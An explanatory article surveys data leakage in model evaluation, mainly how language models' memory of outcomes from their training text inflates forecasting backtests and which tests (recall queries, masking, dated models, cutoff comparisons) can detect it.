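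*Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with 200 rows of random numbers in 10,000 columns, and random yes-or-no answers. The program picks the 25 columns that best match the answers across all 200 rows, and only then splits the data. It reports 76% accuracy on the test rows, although its true accuracy is about 50%. Repeating the whole analysis with shuffled answers would expose the leak, because the program would again pick columns that happened to match the test answers. The leak would go undetected if only the training answers were shuffled, after the columns had been chosen.

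Neither version detects a leaked input like levothyroxine. Once the tester shuffles the diagnoses, the drug no longer matches them, and the score falls to 0.5, as it would without a leak. An even quicker version keeps the model's predictions unchanged and compares them with shuffled answers, which only tests whether the predictions are better than chance. In the simulations for *bioLeak*, it gave a positive result for 84% of the leak-free datasets that contained a real signal.

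### Checking the code

Some leaks are visible in the program that prepares the data. Yang and colleagues built a tool that reads analysis code without running it and traces each dataset from loading to scoring. It distinguishes operations that handle each row separately, such as replacing blanks with a fixed value, from those that combine rows, such as calculating an average. If an operation combines rows before the program separates training data from test data, and the result affects the training data, the tool reports a leak. It also reports when test rows end up in the training data, and when developers repeatedly use the same test set to choose between models.

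The researchers measured the tool's accuracy at 92.9%. They ran it on more than 100,000 public notebooks (documents that mix code with its results) and found leaks in nearly 30%. A more recent tool, *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025), works inside a popular code editor and uses a language model to suggest corrections.

A positive result means the code contains a route for leakage. Roth's figures suggest the effect is often negligible for routine preparation and more serious when developers choose models by their test scores. Yang and colleagues deliberately left out label leakage and splits that ignore time, because recognising them requires understanding what the data mean. For example, code that loads a "levothyroxine" column has the same form as code that loads an "age" column.

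### Checklists and model info sheets

Whether an input is legitimate depends on the model's purpose, so somebody has to state that purpose and defend the inputs. Kapoor and Narayanan propose model info sheets, in which researchers answer 21 questions and argue that the training and test data never mixed, that every input is legitimate, and that the test set represents the population their claims are about. Researchers may justify inputs in groups, but they have to cover all of them.

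They tried the sheets on the four civil war papers with leaks and concluded that the questions would have exposed every leak. This was an easy test, because they already knew what was wrong with the papers. A researcher who thinks an input is legitimate can confidently give wrong answers. The authors acknowledge that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data, and that wrong answers may give reviewers false assurance. Still, a written claim gives reviewers something specific to challenge. REFORMS, a broader 32-item checklist by 19 researchers, has the same limits. Its developers announced it on AI Snake Oil, which calls a checklist "far from enough".

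### What each test requires

| Test | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Comparing the score with expectations | The score and knowledge of the task |
| Single inputs, or inputs that should be useless | Inputs and outcomes, but not the model |
| Telling training data from test data | The inputs from both sets |
| Removing inputs, or shuffling labels, and retraining | Training data, the training procedure and the right to retrain |
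| Permuting inputs | The ability to run the model on altered records, and their outcomes to measure lost accuracy |
| SHAP | The ability to run the model many times; faster versions need its internals |
| Code analysis | The source code |
| Model info sheet | The developer's cooperation, plus code and data to verify the answers |

Customers cannot retrain a model or analyze its code if the vendor keeps the training data and code secret. If the vendor lets them submit altered records, they can still permute groups of inputs and use the slower forms of SHAP. For this they need a complete list of the inputs and a copy of the system that is separate from patient care, because hospitals should not add false prescriptions to real records to test a model. A customer who has only the stored scores can compare those from before and after staff first acted, as the Michigan researchers did with the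 Epic model.

COMPAS is a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Fisher and colleagues wanted to know how much it relies on race and sex. They could not run the program, so they used public records from Broward County to build models that predict its scores. Many different models did this almost equally well, so the researchers calculated the lowest and highest reliance on race and sex among them. They concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. This conclusion holds only if at least one of these models relies on race and sex to the same degree as COMPAS does, and the scores are not enough to confirm this.

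## Outcomes a language model remembers from training

Permuting an input can expose a leak in a table of records, but a language model may have learned the outcome in training, before it receives any input. On 28 July 2020, the photography company Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs. Its share price rose about 318% the next day, and the press covered the episode for months. If a researcher now shows a language model the headline about the loan and asks whether it is good news for the share price, the model may answer from memory, because its training text almost certainly described the rise.

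A language model can use a remembered outcome to answer a researcher's question that was not in its training text. During training, the model adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to give a higher probability to the words that come next in each passage. Many articles mentioned Kodak, July 2020 and a soaring share price together, so training strengthened the association between them. The model is then more likely to give a favourable answer to a new question about Kodak in July 2020. Searching the training text for copies of the test questions would not find this leak.

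*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) defines the effect by comparison with a model trained only on earlier text. For example, a model trained on text up to 2007 might call a 2007 article about the housing market optimistic, while one trained on text that covers the 2008 crash might call it negative. Remembered outcomes can therefore affect tasks that don't look like forecasting, such as listing the risks in a company report, though they usually don't affect a count of the report's words.

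Researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a training cutoff of October 2023, for past values of economic statistics. Its figures for the monthly US unemployment rate were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points for months before the cutoff and 0.26 points for months after it.

Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, looked for predictions that a model could not have made without later information. They gave Meta's Llama 2 70B the openings of 1,000 earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors, from September to November 2019, and asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020. They instructed the model to consider only information up to the call, but 6.8% of its answers mentioned "COVID-19", a name that did not exist at the time of the calls.

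They also gave the model biographies of candidates for the US House of Representatives, and it picked the winner in very close races 70% to 80% of the time. This is weaker evidence because the biographies came from the website Ballotpedia and some may have been updated after the election, in which case the model could have read the result instead of remembering it.

Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, reviewed 80 trading systems based on language models and found that 50 were reported to split their data consistently by time. Backtests of those 50 systems could still be affected by remembered outcomes, because a model's training text may cover the test period.

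### Asking for the outcome alone

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025; revised June 2026) presents a test of whether remembered outcomes affect a model's forecasts. The test involves asking the model two separate questions for each company and date.

The researchers ask the model two questions. For the forecast, they give it a headline and ask whether the news is good, neutral or bad for the share price, which they code as +1, 0 or −1. For the recall query, they give it only the company's name, its ticker (stock-market code) and the date of the next trading day. They then ask whether the share price went up or down that day, with an instruction to answer "unknown" if the model does not recall.

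Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. The researchers read off the probabilities of "up", "down" and "unknown" and calculate what they call lookahead propensity:

lookahead propensity = P(up) + P(down)

If the model gives "unknown" a probability of 0.9, the propensity is about 0.1. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, Llama-3.3-70B gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999 without seeing any headline, so the propensity was almost 1.

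A high propensity suggests that the outcome is present in the model's memory, but it doesn't show that the forecast relied on it. To test that, the researchers fit a regression:

outcome = a + b × forecast + c × propensity + d × (forecast × propensity)

When the forecast is one step higher, for example good instead of neutral, the expected outcome changes by b + d × propensity. If d is positive, the forecasts predict the outcome better where the propensity is high.

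To see why memory would produce this pattern, suppose shares rise or fall by 2% each day with equal probability. A model that uses only the headline gets the direction right 55% of the time. Shares it calls good gain 0.2% on average (0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 2), and shares it calls bad lose 0.2%, so b is 0.2. If the model remembered every outcome, shares it called good would gain 2%. If it remembered half the outcomes and used only the headline for the rest, those shares would gain 1.1% on average. The more outcomes the model remembers and uses, the larger the effect of its forecast, so d is positive.

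This works for labels like "good" and "bad" but can fail for numerical forecasts. Jingyu He (2026) points out in *Discussion of A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* that the test can miss a model with perfect memory. Suppose the honest model above forecasts returns of 0.2% or −0.2%, and actual returns match them on average. A model with perfect memory forecasts 2% or −2%, and the returns match those too. In both cases, one extra percentage point in the forecast goes with one extra percentage point in the return, so d is zero despite a complete leak. The June 2026 revision rules out this case by assumption.

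### Results for Llama-3.3-70B

The researchers applied the test to 91,357 Bloomberg headlines about 1,587 American companies from 2012 to 2023. In a regression on the forecast alone, a one-step increase in the forecast was associated with a 0.209 percentage point higher next-day return. In the full regression, the effect was 0.141 points at a propensity of zero and 0.303 points at a propensity of one. Raising the propensity by one standard deviation increased the forecast's effect by 0.067 points, about 32% of the effect in the first regression.

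They then gave the model the first 1,000 words of each of 106,994 earnings calls and asked whether the company would raise or cut its capital spending, such as on buildings and equipment. The outcome was capital spending two quarters later as a percentage of the company's assets. A one-standard-deviation increase in propensity raised the forecast's effect by about 12%. This result was only just statistically significant, and it depends on few cases, since the propensity was above 0.5 for only 2.1% of the calls.

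Llama-3.3-70B's training cutoff is December 2023. In the headline data, the propensity averaged 0.41 before the cutoff, but every recall query about 2024 produced a propensity below 0.0001. The product term was no longer significant after the cutoff in either application.

### Memory or a confident guess

The sudden drop at the cutoff is good evidence that high propensities come from training text. But a model that guessed a direction for years covered by its training text and answered "unknown" for later years would show the same drop. To check whether the recalled directions were right, Gao and colleagues calculated P(up) − P(down) and tested whether it predicted returns.

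It did so only where the propensity was above the median. In that half of the data, a one-unit increase went with a return 0.306 percentage points higher, after adjusting for the company and the date. This suggests that the model had learned something true about particular companies on particular days. But judging by the spread of returns, the figure should have been at least about 0.8 if the model had recalled every direction correctly. Many of its confident answers were therefore probably wrong. If so, propensity is a noisy measure of memory, which makes a real leak harder to detect.

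A model that answers "unknown" may still remember the outcome. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) trained a simple linear model on the numbers that language models compute internally while processing a question. The linear model estimated statistics such as county unemployment and company assets more accurately than the language models' written answers did. A headline might also trigger a memory that a date alone does not. Conversely, as He notes, the model may recall an outcome when asked directly but not use it when reading the headline.

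The test may be measuring how much attention a company was getting rather than what the model remembers. Propensity was highest in 2020, when the pandemic made share prices unusually volatile. A headline that moves a price by 1% in a quiet month might move it by 5% in a crisis, so forecasts from headlines would be followed by larger price moves in the periods the press covered most. The regression adjusts for the average return on each date, but not for differences between dates in how strongly headlines move prices. The product term could therefore be positive even if the model remembered no outcomes.

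Adding the model's confidence in its reading of the headline did not change the product term. This rules out one alternative explanation, that propensity simply reflects how confident the model is in general.

The test on the period after the cutoff is meant to rule out the effect of attention, since heavily covered companies still existed in 2024. It is a weak check because the propensities for 2024 were all so close to zero that the regression had almost no variation to use. In the spending data, the recalled direction still predicted the outcome after the cutoff, when the model could not have remembered it, so the recall query can pick up something other than memory. The comparison there was among companies in the same industry, so tiny differences in the probabilities may have reflected which companies usually spend more.

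He suggests repeating the analysis with recall queries about the wrong date or company. If the product term comes from memory of a particular event, only queries with the correct company and date should produce it. Comparing companies of similar size and volatility would also help.

The test needs token probabilities, which some companies that sell access to models do not reveal. A tester can instead repeat the recall query with random variation switched on and count the answers, but this is less precise. For example, if the propensity is 0.01, a set of 50 repetitions would contain no "up" or "down" answers about 60% of the time.

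A positive product term also doesn't show how much of a model's performance comes from memory, or which forecasts relied on it. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) addresses the first question more directly by building a currency portfolio entirely from the returns a model remembers and using it as a benchmark. For individual forecasts, He proposes asking the model with and without the company's name and checking whether the name moves the answer towards the recalled outcome. This test is closer to the definition of reliance, but it requires successfully hiding the company's identity from the model.

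### Hiding names and dates

Hiding names is also the most common way to prevent the problem. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) replaced company names in headlines with "Blahblahblah". They also replaced the names of well-known products, because a headline about a new iPhone identifies Apple. GPT-3.5 rated the sentiment of the original and altered headlines, and a simulated trading strategy bought shares after good news and bet against them after bad news. The table gives the average daily return in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

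| Headlines | With names | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web, 2015 to September 2021 | 25.1 | 31.0 |
| Thomson Reuters, 2015 to September 2021 | 10.7 | 13.8 |
| Collected from the web, October 2021 to 2022 | 16.3 | 11.1 |
| Thomson Reuters, October 2021 to 2022 | 6.1 | 12.2 |

GPT-3.5's training text ended in September 2021, so remembering outcomes should have helped the strategy earn more with the original headlines in the period before then. But it earned more when the company names were removed, although the difference was significant at the 5% level only for the Thomson Reuters headlines. Glasserman and Lin concluded that general knowledge about a company distracts the model from the headline's content, and that this effect outweighs any benefit from remembering the next day's return.

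One of their examples suggests that some of this distraction comes from the model's memory of later events. When the drug company Pfizer agreed to buy its competitor Allergan, GPT-3.5 rated the headline as bad news for Allergan, but as good news when the name was hidden. Allergan's shares rose 6% immediately, then fell 15% six months later when the deal collapsed. If the model had learned of the collapse in training, it was relying on information it should not have used, and this made its short-term forecast worse. A backtest can therefore contain leakage even when its score is not inflated.

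Longer texts are much harder to disguise. Sarkar and Vafa removed company names from sections of 100 earnings calls, and GPT-4 still identified 70% of the companies, or 61% when they removed product names too. In a separate test with months and years removed, its guesses of the year had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual years. GPT-4 identified companies more accurately when it received more text, so a method that works for headlines may fail for transcripts.

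Lopez-Lira and colleagues hid names, numbers, places and dates in chief executives' opening statements from earnings calls. One statement discussed production delays, a large order held back at the customer's request, and plans to improve design centres. GPT-4o correctly identified it as coming from the furniture company Ethan Allen's call for the first quarter of 2018. The model also identified every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Those companies are among the most heavily covered in the world, so it would probably identify a smaller share of an average company's calls.

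More recent results are mixed. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), commercial models released in October 2026 had to pick the company behind a disguised news summary from four candidates. All exceeded the 40% limit the researchers set in advance. In *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a trading benchmark replaces tickers and dates with aliases, and attempts to recover both succeeded at most 1.5% of the time. The benchmark's developers worried about clues such as a share's sector and volatility, which fit many companies, whereas a drug approval may fit only one. Recovering both the ticker and the date is also harder than recovering either one.

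A language model can identify a company without remembering its returns, as *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* acknowledges. But remembered outcomes can bias a backtest even when the model cannot identify the company. For example, a model that cannot tell which airline held an earnings call in February 2020 may still have learned in training what happened to airlines that spring.

Hiding more detail reduces this risk but also removes legitimate information. In an example from Sarkar and Vafa, "slow and steady" may be a good sign for a manufacturer but a bad one for a technology company. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) found that when language models judged the tone of earnings calls, the information lost through anonymising was a more serious problem than look-ahead bias. A drop in performance after masking therefore does not measure how much remembered outcomes had inflated the results,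 because the model may also have lost useful context.

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, leave the names in place and try to suppress the memory as the model answers. Their method, FinCAD, finds a prompt that elicits remembered outcomes, then reduces the influence of what it elicits on the forecast. It corrects more strongly for companies and dates where the model seems more confident. For the model it affected most, simulated returns in the training period fell by an average of 67.1%. Returns in 2025 hardly changed for the three larger models, which suggests that the method did little damage to their ordinary forecasting. The test covered only five very large companies, for which such a prompt is probably easiest to find.

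### Training only on dated text

A model cannot remember an outcome if its training text contains nothing from after the decision time. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch, each on web text collected up to a different year from 2013 to 2024. Each model has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens.

They filtered pages by the date on which a web archive had copied them. A page copied in 2015 may date from the 1990s, but it cannot describe anything that happened after 2015. They also had to teach the models to follow instructions. The examples usually used for this are written by people or current language models, and may contain later knowledge. To avoid this, they had a current model turn pages from each year into questions and answers. A program then rejected any that used words not found in the source page, apart from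 words such as conjunctions and pronouns.

Some hindsight could still affect the choice of pages, because current models also helped decide which were suitable. Sarkar and Vafa describe a similar problem with collections of old articles that cover only companies that survived. Every article has the right date, but a model trained on them will be too optimistic about small companies because the ones that failed are missing.

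To measure how much later text improved forecasts, Yan and colleagues used 61,290 cases of a company in the news on a given day, from 2014 to 2024. They forecast each year's returns with the model trained up to the year before, then forecast all the years again with the 2024 model. A one standard deviation increase in the forecast went with a return 28.3 basis points higher for the earlier models and 33.0 basis points higher for the 2024 model. On this measure, later text inflated the result by 4.7 basis points, or about 17%.

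The paper gives more prominence to a different measure, which it calls a premium. The researchers subtracted the earlier model's forecast from the 2024 model's and tested whether the difference predicted returns after controlling for the earlier forecast. A one standard deviation increase in the difference was associated with a return 26.4 basis points higher, which is the premium. It was 40.1 basis points for PIT-4B, another series of dated models with 4 billion parameters, and was not significant for a third series, ChronoGPT.

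The premium is highly significant, but it is not all due to memory. Two analysts who read the same headline will sometimes disagree, and combining their opinions often gives a better forecast than either one alone, even if neither knows the future. The 2024 model could add information in the same way. It also did slightly better than the 2013 model on general language tests. A useful control would be a second model trained on the same year's text as the 2013 model but from a different random starting point. Only the premium beyond what this second model adds could then be attributed to later text.

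Dated models are also much smaller than the models people want to test. Training each of the twelve took about 2,000 hours of processor time, and training a model the size of Llama-3.3-70B for each of a series of past dates would take far more. Although a small dated model can forecast 2015 without remembering outcomes, its forecasts don't show how well a leading commercial model would have forecast that year without such memory.

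## Why scores before and after the training cutoff do not measure leakage

Outside researchers cannot retrain a large commercial model on older text. To look for remembered outcomes, they often compare the model's scores on events from before and after its training cutoff. The usual argument runs as follows:

1. A model cannot remember the outcome of an event from after its cutoff.
2. The model scores better on events from before its cutoff.
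3. The difference between the two scores is therefore inflation.

The argument also needs an unstated assumption, that without leakage the model would have done equally well on both sets of events.

Researchers widely read a drop in scores after the training cutoff as a sign that a model saw the test material in training, according to Zhang, Dev and colleagues in *Test of Time*. For example, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) ranked language models on 208 forecasting questions and again on 94 questions from after their cutoffs. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.53, and the study concluded that leakage had substantially changed the order. Conversely, *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, judged leakage unlikely because fourteen of fifteen models did at least as well on questions whose sources postdated their cutoffs.

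### Models know more about the recent past

Zeyu Zhang and Bradly Stadie argue in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that comparing scores before and after the cutoff wrongly assumes they would be equal without leakage, because models legitimately know more about the period around their cutoff. A model trained on text up to December knows which candidates are ahead in the polls and which court cases are close to a verdict. That helps it answer questions about January, but much of it is out of date by July. The model's scores will therefore be worse on questions about later dates, even if it has never seen the outcome of any question.

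To demonstrate this, they tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff. The questions came from ForecastBench, a public benchmark of questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. They split each model's questions at the middle date and compared the halves. To adjust for question difficulty, they measured how much better each model's Brier score was than the human crowd's.

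GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 did significantly better on the earlier half of their questions, by 0.044 to 0.061 Brier points. The usual check would have flagged all four for leakage, even though the outcomes did not exist when their training text ended. The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff, so its questions covered the shortest period, and its gap of 0.017 was not significant. On questions from that period, March to July 2026, all five models had gaps between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant.

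This suggests that the gap depends on how much time the questions cover. It is weaker evidence that recency is the cause, because the restriction also removed the older questions, which may have been of a different kind. The result also supports the stated cutoffs, as Zhang and Stadie argue, but only partly. If GPT-5.5 had seen text from January and February 2026, dropping the questions from those months would also have closed its gap. Errors like this could explain all four results only if three companies had stated cutoffs that were too early.

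Older models show a similar decline. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, generated questions from each day's news between 2020 and 2024. GPT-3.5's training text ended in September 2021, so it could not have remembered the answers to questions from later years, but its accuracy on true-or-false questions still fell from 59.4% for 2022 to 57.1% for 2023 and 56.1% for 2024. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell and then partly recovered. Most models also got worse over time when the researchers gave them the article containing the answer, so missing news cannot fully explain the decline. Dai and colleagues attribute it to outdated representations inside the models, though the questions may also have become harder.

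### Why more questions do not help

Let m be a model's average Brier score on events from before its cutoff, m₀ the score it would have had without leakage, and B the inflation. Lower Brier scores are better, so leakage reduces the score:

m = m₀ − B

A backtest measures m. After the cutoff there is no leakage, so the test measures m₀ there, but m₀ may have been different for earlier events. Zhang and Stadie prove that the scores alone only establish that

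0 ≤ B ≤ 1 − m

The lower limit assumes that leakage never makes the average score worse. The upper limit holds because no Brier score can exceed 1. Every value of m₀ between m and 1 is consistent with the observed scores, so every value of B between the limits is possible.

Suppose a model scores 0.12 before its cutoff and 0.18 after it, where lower is better, and let m₀ be the score it would have had on the earlier questions without leakage. If m₀ was 0.12, there was no inflation and recency explains the whole gap. If m₀ was 0.18, the inflation was 0.06, which is the usual conclusion. If the earlier questions were harder and m₀ was 0.25, the inflation was 0.13, more than twice the gap. Asking another million questions would measure the 0.12 more precisely but would not determine m₀.

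The formal upper limit in this example is 0.88, which is far too pessimistic because a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. But even if a tester assumes that the model would have done at least that well, the range is still 0 to 0.13.

For the same reason, equal scores before and after the cutoff do not show that a test is free of leakage. In *Test of Time*, eight leading models showed no drop after their cutoffs on questions that a language model wrote from research papers. Fill-in-the-blank questions made from the same papers did show a drop after the cutoffs. Rewording problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark with dated problems, removed a drop that earlier work had reported, although the solutions stayed the same. The inference in *ORQA* is therefore unsafe. Rewording may also have stopped the models from using what they had memorised, in which case they relied less on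 material that was still in their training data.

### Half a memory gives most of the benefit

A model may remember an outcome only vaguely. Zhang and Stadie describe this as a forecast that moves part of the way from an honest forecast H towards the outcome Y, which is 1 or 0:

P = (1 − w)H + wY

Here w is the fraction of the distance that memory moves the forecast. Subtracting Y from both sides gives P − Y = (1 − w)(H − Y), so the remaining error is 1 − w times the honest error. The Brier score squares the error. If the honest forecast's Brier score is b, the leaky one's is (1 − w)²b, and the saving is

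b − (1 − w)²b = b × w(2 − w)

Suppose a model forecasts an event at 0.6 without using leaked information, and the event happens. Its Brier score is 0.16. If memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to 1, to 0.8, the score falls to 0.04. This drop is three quarters of the improvement that full recall would give. Moving the forecast only a tenth of the way to 1 gives 19% of that improvement.

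How much leakage reduces the squared error also depends on how wrong the honest forecast was. Suppose the event happened. If the honest forecast was 0.9, a perfect memory of the outcome reduces the error by 0.01. If it was 0.2, a partial memory that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome reduces the error by 0.48. Leakage should therefore inflate a backtest most on events that surprised people, which are also the events on which forecasting skill is most worth demonstrating.

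The formula does not cover misleading memories, such as GPT-3.5's apparent knowledge that the Allergan deal would collapse. It also applies only to squared errors. If the score is the share of programming problems solved, a model that remembers half the solutions gets only half the possible benefit.

### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

Separating leakage from recency requires information from outside the backtest, such as the training cutoff date. Knowledge of current affairs goes out of date gradually, while memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff. A tester can therefore compare questions that resolved just before and just after the cutoff and look for a sudden rise in error, a method known as regression discontinuity. Gao and colleagues found an abrupt fall in lookahead propensity at the cutoff, which is a similar sign of memory.

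The method assumes that without leakage the error would change smoothly through the cutoff. A sudden change in the mix of questions would break this assumption. The tester also has to know the cutoff, and companies' stated dates can be wrong or too simple. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates at which the answers suddenly got worse. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B the drop came in September 2023, although the company's stated cutoff was July 2024. Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops, in February 2023 and December 2024, perhaps because its developers trained it in stages. *Dated Data* (2024) traces similar mismatches partly to web archives that contain much older material than their dates suggest.

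A model's training data may also cover events after its stated cutoff. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o that its cutoff was November 2023, a month later than the official one. It then gave the correct date of a meeting that month between the American and Chinese presidents, which it had not done without the prompt. The answer could have been a guess, since the press was discussing the visit in October. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events from after the model's release. This helps a tester find questions about events outside the training data. It does not help a tester looking for a sudden change in scores at the cutoff, because the further apart the two groups of questions are, the more recency contributes to the difference between them.

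Even with the right cutoff date, the difference between scores before and after it can understate leakage. Training data contains little about events from the last weeks before the cutoff because few people have written about them yet, so leakage raises scores on those events less. Some outcomes are also practically settled before the cutoff but become official afterwards, so leakage can raise scores after the cutoff too.

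The jump measures leakage only near the cutoff. To estimate leakage for earlier years, a tester has to take the trend in scores on the clean questions and extend it backwards. When Zhang and Stadie tried this with GPT-4o's results on coding problems, the correction ranged from −0.105 to +0.172, depending on the curve they fitted and how much data they used.

### Comparing with a clean model

Another remedy is to run the same questions on a control model that cannot have seen the outcomes. Suppose the model under test has a Brier score of 0.12 on the earlier events and 0.18 on the later ones, while the control goes from 0.16 to 0.20. The model under test got worse by 0.06, but the control got worse by 0.04 without any leakage, so the tester attributes only the remaining 0.02 to leakage. This method is called difference in differences. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026)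 uses a similar comparison between models to support a before-and-after gap.

One model can be better than the other, but without leakage both scores would have to change by the same amount. An old or weak control often fails this requirement. If its knowledge ended years before any of the questions, it has no recent knowledge to lose, so the calculation counts the benefit of the other model's more recent knowledge as leakage. If the control's knowledge goes out of date faster than the other model's, the calculation can hide real leakage.

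Good controls are scarce. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined 12 models and 11 benchmarks, and for nine of the benchmarks, every model had a cutoff late enough that its training data could have included the questions. The dated models of Yan and colleagues are clean but probably too small to match a leading model. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents the accuracy of its own dated models as a conservative lower bound on what forecasters could have predicted. This is a more modest use than as a control, and it does not require the dated models to match a leading model.

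### Asking the question in different words

Zhang and Stadie also propose a check that needs neither a cutoff nor a control model. The tester asks each question in several wordings, averages the forecasts to reduce the effect of any one wording, and tests whether the average forecast P is correlated with its remaining error, Y − P.

An honest, well-calibrated forecaster's forecasts are uncorrelated with its errors (outcome minus forecast) because, for example, events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Partial memory of the outcomes moves forecasts only part of the way toward them. Suppose the honest forecast H is always 0.5 and the model gives the remembered outcome a weight w of 0.5. The model then forecasts 0.75 for every event that happens and 0.25 for every event that doesn't. The error is 0.25 when the forecast is high and −0.25 when it is low, so forecast and error are positively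 correlated. Their covariance is w(1 − w) times the average of H(1 − H), which is 0.0625 here.

The check cannot detect perfect memory. If w is 1, every forecast equals the outcome, so there are no errors and the covariance is zero, as it is for a model with no memory. The check can also miss leakage in overconfident models, whose high forecasts are too high, because overconfidence produces a negative covariance that can hide the leak. The tester therefore has to recalibrate the model first, on questions known to be free of leakage. In a trial on Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba, the pooled result was significant with one recalibration method but not with another, so the researchers use the check to detect leakage, not to measure it.

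### Models with planted leakage

To test these methods on models whose leakage they knew, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 base model on the same 95 million tokens of ordinary text, mixed with invented news-style documents. The documents covered forecasting questions that resolved before April 2026, which served as a simulated training cutoff. Both models got the same documents, except that the outcomes were removed for one of them. Both therefore gained up-to-date background, but only one saw the answers. The researchers randomly assigned each of 988 questions 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of its document.

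Scores were not inflated on questions with no documents. One copy of an article improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 copies by about 0.04 and 64 copies by 0.063. A single article can therefore have a small effect, but this was further training of a finished base model, and one article among trillions of tokens may have less effect.

The researchers estimated w from how far the leaky twin's probabilities had moved, then used the partial-memory rule to predict the saving for questions of different difficulty. The prediction fell within the margin of error in seven of ten groups. With 64 copies, the saving rose from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions to 0.128 on the hardest. The rule predicted an even larger saving on the hardest questions because it used the same w for all of them. The actual w was about 0.5 on the easier questions and 0.16 on the hardest, so the model used its memory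 less where it would have helped most.

The leaky twin had a jump of 0.052 at the pretend cutoff, while the clean twin's jump of 0.012 was not significant. The simple before-and-after gap worked just as well here, at 0.053 for the leaky twin and 0.001 for the clean one. These results confirm that a jump can reveal leakage, but not that it is a better check than the before-and-after gap. The argument against using that gap relies on the theorem and on the gaps in leading models.

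The jump was also about twice the true inflation, which averaged 0.024 per question. Most of the planted outcomes (83%) were "no", and the leaky twin became more likely to answer "no" to every question. This barely worsened its Brier score on the earlier questions, but more of the later events happened, so it worsened the score on those questions by 0.028. Neither a gap nor a jump can distinguish earlier scores that are too good from later scores that are too bad.

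The paraphrase check detected the planted leakage only after the researchers recalibrated both twin models and subtracted the clean twin's result. A tester cannot do that subtraction for a commercial model, because it has no clean twin.

### Results for current models

Zhang and Stadie first applied the methods to LiveCodeBench, where earlier work had documented leakage. They tested whether the difference in success rate between each model and controls with later cutoffs jumped at the model's own cutoff. It jumped by 9.0 percentage points for GPT-4o and 9.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no significant jump at the other dates tested. They did not clearly detect leakage in four newer models. GPT-5's result was −11.9 points because the controls improved more than GPT-5 did on the later problems, which breaks the assumption behind the comparison.

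The forecasting test compared five models with GPT-5, whose training cutoff came before all the questions used, and split the questions at July 2025. Positive numbers suggest leakage.

| Model | Before-and-after gap | Gap minus GPT-5's gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.060 | 0.020 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.039 | 0.000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.024 | −0.016 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.009 | −0.031 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.006 | −0.034 |

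None of the adjusted gaps is significantly above zero. Using the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo as the control instead of GPT-5 raised Qwen3.5's adjusted gap from 0.020 to 0.055. A weak control is expected to raise the gap, but neither figure is significant.

These results do not rule out leakage. Qwen3.5's developers give its cutoff only as 2026, so the model may have memorized outcomes from before and after July 2025, and equal inflation in both periods would cancel out. The significantly negative results for GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 suggest that GPT-5 is an imperfect match for them. The smallest effect the comparisons could reliably detect ranged from 0.046 to 0.098, depending on the model, and the planted documents had produced a jump of only 0.052.

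A separate search for jumps at the stated cutoffs of DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 also found no significant ones. Its controls, MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7, had cutoffs in January 2026 and could have memorized many of the same outcomes. GPT-5.5 had a better control, because ForecastBench had stored forecasts that GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1 made before the questions resolved. Compared with those forecasts, GPT-5.5 had a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). Jumps at dates where no model had a cutoff were at most 0.048.

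This is fairly good evidence that GPT-5.5 used remembered outcomes, but only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff. Moving the assumed cutoff 60 days earlier left 18 questions before it, and the result no longer fitted a single jump in December. A tester also can't correct GPT-5.5's other backtests by subtracting 0.078, because the jump applies only to events near the cutoff and may include damage to later forecasts, as it did in the twins.

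## Hindsight in case descriptions and retrieved pages

A language model tested only on events after its training cutoff cannot have learned their outcomes in training. But it may still find an outcome in the text it reads during the test, such as a web page updated after the event.

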